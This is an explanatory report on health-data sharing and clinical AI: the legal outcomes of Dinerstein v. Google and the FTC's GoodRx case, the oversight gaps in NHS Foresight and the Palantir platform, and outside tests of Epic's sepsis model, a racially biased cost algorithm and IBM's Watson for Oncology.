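Under HIPAA, a record counts as de-identified if the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, including any date more exact than a year, or if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. Dinerstein argued that the university had not removed the dates and that an expert assessment was either missing or wrong. But sharing dates is not unlawful in itself, because HIPAA also lets researchers who sign a data use agreement receive a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer thought the transfer appeared to meet this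 rule and another for research approved by an ethics board.

The defendants did less well on the question of payment. In return for the records, the university got a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. HIPAA's definition of a sale includes payment in kind, and the hospital had promised patients that it would get their written permission before selling their information. The university argued that a sale requires money, and Google called the arrangement a mutual exchange of research information. Pallmeyer rejected both arguments and held that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged a sale and a broken promise. She assumed that his factual claims were true, as judges do at this stage, so her ruling did not establish that the university had sold anything.

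The judge dismissed the case anyway in September 2020. The contract claim required a financial loss, which Dinerstein could not show. He argued that he had overpaid for treatment because the price included privacy he did not get, but she would not award damages for an unknown fraction of a hospital bill. He also asked for a royalty, which she said normally compensates people for the use of their property, and he had not shown that he owned his medical data in that sense. His consumer fraud claim also failed for lack of financial loss.

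Dinerstein also asked the judge to recognise a claim for breach of medical confidentiality. Illinois courts had not done so, and she declined to be the first. A patient in England could have relied on the common law duty of confidentiality.

The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023, but on the ground that Dinerstein lacked standing. To have standing in a federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury. Pallmeyer had decided that a broken contract was injury enough, although she called it "a close call". The appeals court disagreed, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023). It also held that the risk of Google identifying Dinerstein in future was not enough, especially as he had not alleged that Google had taken any steps to do so. The court changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing, according to the docket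 on PacerMonitor, and so did not decide whether the university had sold the records.

Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) draws too broad a lesson from the ruling. The law firm reads it to mean that a company is not liable for holding such data without "some bad intent or actual bad act", and credits the defendants with adequate precautions. But the case ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence, so no court examined how well the university had redacted its notes.

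Under the ruling, patients who sue need to show that a company has identified them or harmed them in some other way, but the proof would usually be on the company's own computers. Other courts may be more receptive to the contract argument. Garmisa reports that judges in New York and the District of Columbia have since rejected the appeals court's approach to it.

### GoodRx and the Health Breach Notification Rule

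A regulator can bring a case without showing that it was injured. In February 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against GoodRx, a company that offers prescription drug discounts and online medical appointments. More than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx's website or apps since January 2017.

According to the FTC's complaint, GoodRx promised never to share personal health information with advertisers, but then shared it for years. It sent details of users' medications and health conditions to Facebook, Google, the advertising company Criteo and others. In August 2019, for example, it compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook to find their profiles and show them health advertisements.

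The FTC also alleged that GoodRx let the recipients use the data for their own purposes, including research and development. GoodRx displayed a seal on its telehealth page that falsely suggested the company complied with HIPAA. The company had no adequate written policies on privacy or data sharing until a consumer watchdog exposed the practice in February 2020.

The FTC relied on both its general power to act against deceptive companies and the Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule requires companies that keep personal health records for consumers to tell their users, the FTC and sometimes the media about certain breaches, as WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First of Its Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023) explains. The FTC said that the rule covered GoodRx because people could use its service to track their prescriptions, refills and purchases.

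The rule dated from 2009, but the FTC had never enforced it before the GoodRx case, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces First Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*. The FTC treated the company's own unauthorised sharing as a data breach, a term most people associate with hackers. The agency had warned health apps in September 2021 that they must comply with the rule, but by then GoodRx's sharing had been public knowledge for more than a year.

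GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, which is less than three cents for each person who had visited or used its services. The other terms were more demanding:

- GoodRx may never again share users' health data with outside companies for advertising.
- It needs users' express consent to share the data for other purposes, and must say which kinds of information it will disclose.
- It must direct the companies that received the data to delete it, and tell users about the breaches and the FTC's action.
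- It must publish a schedule for how long it keeps data, with reasons for collecting it, and set up a full privacy programme.

An FTC official told reporters that the agency expected "a significant impact on the marketplace", according to Axios' *GoodRx fined $1.5M for sharing health data with Facebook and Google* (2023). HealthITSecurity's *DOJ Finalizes FTC Settlement With GoodRx* reported that the Justice Department later announced that the FTC's settlement with GoodRx was final.

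The FTC brings a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and GoodRx settled without admitting wrongdoing. No court tested the allegations, so they carry less weight as findings of fact than the ICO's ruling on the Royal Free. But the order was a tougher sanction than the Royal Free's undertaking, because it came with a penalty and has the force of law.

### Legality and public trust

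Nobody has shown that Project Nightingale broke the law. Best Lawyers argued that if Ascension had done the same work with Cerner, an established health records company, there would have been "no whistleblowers, no public backlash, no OCR investigation". This is probably right, though it can make the public seem simply unfair to Google.

Patients had some reason to treat Google differently from a health records company, which does not usually know where they have been or what they have searched for. Dinerstein's argument depended on this difference, though he had no evidence that Google had exploited it. The GoodRx case later gave people another reason to worry, since the FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared health data with advertising companies despite explicitly promising not to.

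Google made promises about Ascension's records too, and may well have kept them. But patients heard them only after a newspaper had revealed the transfer, when they sounded like excuses. They would have been more convincing in August 2018, before Google had any of the records. Google now seems willing to do such work without a code name. *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company publicly launched an AI product for hospitals that it says can connect scattered records.

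The lack of a published outcome did not help Google or Ascension either. If the Office for Civil Rights had published a decision clearing the project, they could have cited its reasons. The Royal Free's patients eventually received a public account of which rules the hospital had broken and what it had to fix, while Ascension's patients still have little more than the two companies' assurances.

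## Have later NHS data projects avoided the same failures?

Foresight and the Federated Data Platform, two NHS projects that came after the Royal Free ruling, went through more outside review than Streams did, but both still surprised people who should have known how the NHS was using patient records. In 2025, family doctors learned that researchers had trained Foresight, an AI model, on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. In 2026, NHS England admitted it had wrongly stated in a data protection impact assessment that only its own staff could see identifiable records in one part of the Federated Data Platform.

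### How Foresight works

Foresight is a generative model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyse de-identified records but cannot export them. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a dataset of about 57 million people and more than 10 billion medical events, from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a research poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives the number of patients as 51 million.

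The team built the model on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to use, according to ZME Science. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Ellershaw and colleagues turned each patient's coded records into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 40,000 diagnoses, operations, medications and other events. One patient's history might run from a diabetes diagnosis to a prescription and then a hospital admission. The model estimates which event is likely to come next. If it adds that event to the history and predicts again, it can generate a possible future for the patient, which the researchers can compare with what happened.

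They hoped to use the model to forecast demand for care, find patients at high risk and imitate clinical trials by estimating how a patient's medical history might have continued under another treatment.

Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. NHS staff had to check any results before they left the environment. Some risk of identifying patients remained. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, gives the example of a woman with three children, whose dates of birth are probably a combination unique to her and link to everything else in her record. Matt Dinerstein made a similar argument about Google, but researchers inside a locked environment have much less outside data to compare with the records than Google does. The doctors objected mainly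 to the purpose.

### What the approvals covered

The researchers got the records through a programme on heart disease and Covid-19, led by the research institute Health Data Research UK. NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, had signed one data sharing agreement for the whole programme. *NHS* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, lists eight reviews of the agreement by NHS Digital's independent advisers between June 2020 and November 2022, and advice in June 2020 and July 2021 from a professional advisory group that included GPs' representatives. After that, each project needed approval only from the programme's own board, including the NHS representative on it.

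The independent advisers never reviewed Foresight. In another answer, *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), the minister confirmed that neither they nor the Advisory Group for Data, which replaced them, had looked at individual projects. She listed about 70 projects under the agreement. The GP group last gave advice in July 2021, and medConfidential says Foresight began in 2023.

The joint GP IT committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said it had not known that anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether "the correct processes were followed", according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

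Doctors had a legal as well as a professional reason to care, because each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college at the time, said GPs wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused it on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* quotes a spokesperson saying that patient privacy was "central to this project". NHS England also pointed out that the GP group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The group had done so, but about two years before Foresight began.

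The researchers had a better argument about purpose. The programme's list describes Foresight as a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". Their announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, says the work was restricted to Covid-related research. In an August 2026 preprint, they wrote that they had generated predictions for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the passage.

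Most of the announcement, though, promises broader benefits, including early warning of heart attacks and new diagnoses, and help with planning across the NHS. The "indirect" outcomes of a pandemic that disrupted most healthcare could include almost any illness. A model trained on 40,000 kinds of event can also make predictions about most of them, whatever purpose its makers stated. The work might still have counted as Covid research, but the GP group should have had the chance to consider whether it did before training began.

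### What has happened since the pause

NHS England soon stopped the programme's board from approving its own projects. medConfidential, a campaign group, cites minutes of the Advisory Group for Data from 5 June 2025, which show that new projects would have to go to the advisory group instead. A week later, the advisory group considered the projects that the board had already approved and did not support most of them. This is medConfidential's reading, but it gives the dates and item numbers of the public minutes. If that reading is right, the board had been applying a lower standard than NHS England's own advisers.

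The ICO does not seem to have published a decision on Foresight. It withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). medConfidential, which had complained about the project, gives the fullest account of the outcome. It reports that Health Data Research UK told the ICO it made no decisions about access, and that the ICO accepted this and treated NHS England as the controller. The complaint then went no further.

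In the same article, the group reports that the ICO found the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. Both could be true, because breaking an NHS procedure does not always break data protection law. Outsiders can't tell whether both are true without the ICO's findings, and medConfidential says in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the investigation report does not seem to be public.

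medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what Health Data Research UK told the ICO, since it gives one of the institute's email addresses for people who want access to the data. That is weak evidence, because whoever answers the emails may not make the decisions. The minister's answers are more useful here. A project needed approval from the NHS representative and from the board as a whole, so NHS England did not decide alone.

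The preprint also shows that the work was at an early stage. The researchers had trained several versions of the model and run some first tests, but had not asked NHS staff to check any results for release. medConfidential asks what the project's public claims were based on. The researchers had earlier results from a smaller version of Foresight that used data from two NHS trusts, but these could not show that the national model worked. NHS England still claimed in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

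medConfidential described the project as still paused after the preprint came out. Neither the researchers nor NHS England seems to have announced a date for restarting it or a decision to end it.

Meanwhile, the government has loosened the limit on the GP data. In November 2025, it was planning a formal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research", according to a Digital Health story reposted on MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* page. medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* reports that by March 2026 the health secretary had signed a direction giving the pandemic data to UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers. The group regards this as a broken promise. The volunteers had at least agreed to take part in research, unlike most people in Foresight's dataset. Ministers also made the change through a formal direction that people could read and oppose.

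### What NHS England got wrong about Palantir's access

The Federated Data Platform connects records such as waiting lists, bed numbers and operating theatre schedules, which hospitals and other NHS bodies keep in separate systems. In 2023, Palantir, an American data analysis company, won the £330 million contract to provide it. NHS trusts have their own sections of the platform, and NHS England runs the national ones.

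The dispute was about a national section of the platform called the National Data Integration Tenant. NHS England uses it to collect identifiable records and prepare them for use elsewhere on the platform, partly by de-identifying them. It holds only a few datasets, including some on cancer waiting times and on patients whom hospitals monitor at home.

NHS England approved its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), *NDIT* (2025), in July 2025. It published the document on 9 January 2026, according to its *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026) page. The National Data Guardian and the ICO had reviewed the DPIA, which limited access to identifiable information to NHS staff.

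In May 2026, however, the *Financial Times* reported on internal briefing papers showing that NHS England had agreed to create an administrative role that would let outside contractors see identifiable data (Horton, 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*).

Many members of the public then wrote to Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, as part of a campaign called Not With My NHS Data. On 3 June, she published a statement saying that her office had not known about the contractors' access (National Data Guardian). She had asked NHS England to explain the inconsistency and to correct its public documents where necessary. She also wanted it to tell her promptly about any significant change that might affect public trust. NHS England first replied that it was working with her and would update the DPIA (Digital Health, *Data guardian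 seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access*, 2026).

NHS England gave its full answer in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. It admitted that the DPIA "contained an error in how it described supplier access" and apologised for any confusion. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to support the system around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular projects.

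NHS England defended the access itself. It said the engineers could use the data only on its instructions and did not routinely look at patient records. They needed security clearance, a team at NHS England audited their activity every month, and administrative access had to be reconfirmed every three months. NHS England also said its website had always been clear that suppliers' staff might get access for approved purposes. That helps to show it was not keeping the access secret, but it also means it had been publishing two incompatible accounts.

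The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, overstates the admission. NHS England admitted an error, and Byrne did not accuse it of hiding anything on purpose.

It is less clear when the DPIA became wrong. The *Financial Times* story described a new role, which suggests that NHS England changed the arrangements after the review. But in her update of 28 July, Byrne reported that the original DPIA "did not accurately reflect the operational arrangements in place" (National Data Guardian, 2026). If so, she and the ICO reviewed an inaccurate description from the start.

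Byrne, who has no power to investigate, also wrote that her office could not independently verify NHS England's claim that the access was technically necessary. She said the incident had shown how quickly confidence erodes when people are surprised by who can see their data and why. She still supported the platform's aims and said NHS England had generally taken her office's concerns seriously.

There is no evidence that any of the engineers misused patient records, and 36 is a small number for a national IT system. The error matters because reviewers are supposed to be able to learn from a DPIA who can see the data, and this one was wrong about that.

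### Palantir's position and the question of GP data

Palantir does not seem to have commented publicly on the error. In February 2026, one of its senior executives argued in a briefing note to a health minister that the case for joining up GP and hospital data was "unarguable". The campaign group Foxglove, which wants Palantir out of the NHS, obtained the note. Campbell (2026), in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, points out that ministers had told MPs in 2023 that "GP data will not be part of the national platform". Palantir knew this, and advised the minister to "get ahead of" the controversy and explain the change.

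Joined-up records could benefit doctors and patients, and a company is entitled to say so, but Palantir also had a commercial interest in a bigger platform. *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that by September five GP surgeries in England were feeding patient data into it. If that data stays in a local section, this would not necessarily break the 2023 promise, which covered the national platform.

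James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of data sharing, with roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). But Byrne said in her June statement that the national opt-out covers research and planning, and did not apply to Palantir's platform at the time because the NHS was using it only to support care. She removed this passage in July because it was outside the scope of the dispute and might have caused confusion. If the passage was correct, people who opted out because of Palantir withdrew their data from medical research but left it on the platform.

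NHS England says the platform is already speeding up cancer diagnosis and helping hospitals treat thousands more patients each month. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs in June that nobody could be sure of the benefits without a proper evaluation, and that the first evaluation would not produce results for years (Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence*, 2026). Another witness, Matt Hennessy of NHS Greater Manchester, said some waiting lists had shrunk because staff used the platform to remove people who had died or no longer needed treatment. This is useful, but it does not mean the remaining patients are treated sooner.

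On 16 November, the government announced that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029. Frith said this would give the NHS time to end its "over-dependence" on one supplier (*WIN*, Good Law Project, 2026). Good Law Project called the announcement a victory, but an MP on the committee had said the contract would end in 2027 unless the government extended it. The announcement therefore seems to give Palantir two more years. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reported that the search for a replacement will start in late 2027.

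### What improved after 2015

The secure environment was the clearest improvement. DeepMind held the Royal Free's records itself, but Foresight's data and model stayed under NHS control, so NHS England could stop the work as soon as doctors objected. No results had left the system.

Patients and journalists also had more information this time. The public learned from a magazine how many records DeepMind held, whereas NHS England itself published the DPIA for its platform. The document was wrong, but because it was public, campaigners could compare it with the leaked papers and ask Byrne about the difference. Her office also has a legal footing that Fiona Caldicott's lacked in 2016. It still relies on persuasion, but that worked fairly quickly here, with NHS England apologising within two months of Byrne's first statement.

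The reviewers were less successful at finding problems in advance. In 2015, the Royal Free and DeepMind did not ask the relevant outside bodies about the transfer. Foresight's reviewers approved a research programme before the model existed, and the platform's reviewers approved a description of access that did not match the engineers' accounts. In both of these later cases, NHS England could truthfully say that independent experts had been involved, but the experts had not reviewed what it was actually doing.

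Again, the parties disagreed about who was responsible. DeepMind had said it was only following the Royal Free's instructions, and Health Data Research UK reportedly told the ICO that NHS England made the decisions about Foresight. GPs were legally responsible for the original records, but their representatives found out about the model only after the researchers had trained it.

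## What happens when a clinical model is used before outsiders test it?

Software built on lawfully obtained patient records can still fail. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alert before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases at one large medical centre. Another widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, and IBM sold cancer software that was trained on invented patient cases.

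### How well Epic's model predicted sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

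*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) described this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a common mistake. The AUC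 measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, so a nurse cannot use it to work out how many alerts will be right.

The sepsis model's performance depends on the score set to trigger an alert. Michigan used a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases. It also raised alerts during 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients went on to develop sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already started treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

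In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had trained the model to predict which patients hospitals would bill for sepsis, and billing codes are unreliable. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had used a definition of sepsis that meant little to hospitals or patients, though its analysis was not wrong.

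A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It said the model would probably have picked up 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also told MedCity News that customers could see the full formula, and cited a study at the University of Colorado's health system in which the model beat the hospital's existing warning score.

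The argument about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The first version also had fixed coefficients, so hospitals could not retrain it on their own patients. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because some of them might well have benefited from earlier treatment, as long as staff were not already ignoring the alerts.

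### Alerts that followed the doctors

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model could spot sepsis before doctors did. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and calculated the AUC three times:

- It was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to the patient's discharge.
- It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.
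- It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, when they also left out predictions made after a doctor had ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis.

A sepsis model can appear accurate because it picks up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders go into the patient's record and the model raises its score. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A developer could therefore honestly report a high AUC even though doctors were getting alerts about patients they were already treating.

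Hospitals still adopted the model after the 2021 warning. Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, switched on the first version in December 2022, about a month after Epic had released a replacement. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the system's two emergency departments over the following year. The alert's median warning time was zero minutes. It caught 14.7% of cases when they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of the alert, and about 42% when they counted the whole hospital visit.

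### Is the revised model better?

Epic changed much of what the critics had complained about. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

Three groups have published outside tests of the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026)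 covers 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. The figures below are per hospital visit.

| Study | Trained on local patients? | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

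This time independent testing supported Epic's own AUC figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86 in the version Wong and colleagues cite. The new model also beat the old one at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, and its AUC was still at least 0.80 when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop for predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

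False alarms remain a problem. Staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next twelve hours. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients became ill before the model had a blood count, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Including them lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

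Tuttle and colleagues think the usual way of calculating the AUC overstates how well models like this perform. It takes each patient's highest score, although staff see a stream of scores and must decide how to respond to each alert. When the researchers judged every prediction separately, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from six to 24 for every true one. Local training might have helped, since Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a similar method. But the difference shows how much a developer can improve a result by choosing what to count.

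Nobody has yet shown convincingly that either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the model to fewer deaths. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, so other changes could explain the result.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still had the original. Michigan used the original for live alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Once staff rely on a system, even a poor one, it is harder to turn it off for a proper test.

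*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair defence of the new model, but the response is weaker because many hospitals still use the old one.

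Sepsis software can be reviewed by outsiders before it reaches the market. In May 2026, the rival company Bayesian Health announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, had cleared its sepsis tool, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs to enrol in programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were.

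The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer trained the algorithm to predict what each patient would cost. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same illnesses. The algorithm learned this pattern and predicted that Black patients would continue to cost less.

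Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. An algorithm that predicts cost will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the programme more.

Patients ranked at or above the 97th percentile qualified for help automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

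*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer, which the paper does not name, repeated the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the result and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost.

This failure was different from Epic's disappointing results at Michigan, because the algorithm could have predicted costs accurately at every hospital in the country and still been unfair to Black patients.

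### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM said that 230 hospitals used it and that it covered 13 cancers. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented internally a year earlier. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises the slides.

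According to the documents, engineers had made up a small number of cancer cases, and one or two doctors had taught the system which treatments to recommend for them. STAT concluded that Watson was reproducing those doctors' preferences rather than finding patterns in real patients' outcomes. Some of its advice conflicted with national guidelines. In one example, it recommended that a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding receive a drug that carried a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

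A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases. According to the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favourable results.

IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Morris (2018), and said it had released 11 updates in the past year. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped train Watson, said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from tests of the system and had not gone to real patients. STAT found no deaths resulting from the advice, according to Healthcare Dive.

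If Sloan Kettering was right about the tests, the tests served part of their purpose by exposing dangerous advice. But IBM was already selling the product, and hospitals complained about the version they had bought. No regulator or court ruled on the allegations, but they are somewhat credible because they came from a senior IBM doctor's presentations.

Sloan Kettering also defended the invented cases, arguing that treatments change quickly, so old records can teach a system outdated medicine, and that invented cases can include a wider range of treatments. This is a reasonable argument for using some invented cases, but it does not explain why there were so few, or why IBM sold the product before enough independent doctors had checked its advice on real patients. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners, in 2022.

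### What outsiders could see

Outsiders could detect the sepsis model's poor performance without seeing how it worked. The Michigan researchers needed only the scores, the times the model produced them and the patients' later diagnoses, all of which the hospital already had. Epic's customers could see the formula, but it was more useful for explaining the poor performance than for detecting it. Any large hospital could have made the same check before switching on the alerts by running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version.

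The flaw in the cost algorithm was harder to catch, because an ordinary accuracy test would have compared its predictions with actual costs and could easily have given a good result. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually full information, including the algorithm's inputs and objective, but a health system with only the scores could still have checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. It would have been more likely to make that comparison if it knew the algorithm predicted cost, which a developer can disclose in a sentence without giving away any code.

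Doctors could compare Watson's advice with national guidelines and see that some of it was wrong, much as researchers later tested ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently patients needed care. But the doctors could not tell from the advice alone that the training cases were invented. They had to rely on IBM to disclose that, and in July 2018 IBM was still saying it had trained Watson on data from real patients.

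## What reasons were given for moving quickly, and do they hold up?

Companies and hospitals gave several reasons for starting work before outsiders had checked their plans. The most serious was that patients die while a useful tool waits for approval. Researchers have tested this claim using Streams, the Royal Free's kidney app. They found that staff missed fewer kidney injuries once they had the app, but saw no clear sign that more patients recovered.

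### Delay costs lives

DeepMind responded to the ICO's ruling the day it came out. Suleyman and King (2017) began *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* by claiming that dozens of people in UK hospitals would "die preventably" that day from conditions such as sepsis and acute kidney injury, because staff had missed the warning signs.

The Royal Free's practice before Streams strengthens this argument. Doctors usually looked at blood results in batches at the end of the working day, and laboratory staff phoned the ward about worrying ones. A patient whose kidneys began to fail in the morning could wait hours for someone to notice. If an app cuts that wait to minutes, a month spent on approvals may harm patients, even though nobody will be able to identify which ones.

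Royal Free London was less careful with its numbers. In November 2016, it said that 10,000 people a year die in UK hospitals "through entirely preventable causes". Six months later, it cited an estimate that up to 40,000 die preventably from conditions like acute kidney injury. They can't both be right, since the smaller number was meant to cover every preventable cause. In 2018, it gave 40,000 as the number of deaths that acute kidney injury causes, which is a different claim, because doctors can't prevent every death from a disease.

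Suleyman and King also admitted that in their "determination to achieve quick impact" they had underestimated how complex the NHS and its data rules were. They said the first contract should have been much more detailed about the project and the rules for handling patient information, and that DeepMind should have publicised the work when it began. They also said that in its "initial rush" to build things with nurses and doctors, DeepMind had not done enough to let patients question its priorities. By then DeepMind had published its later contracts, held an event for patients and appointed nine independent reviewers.

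This is franker than most corporate apologies. But the ICO's main complaint was that the hospital had no legal basis for sending the records, and Suleyman and King did not say that DeepMind should have refused to take them until it had one.

### What Streams did for patients

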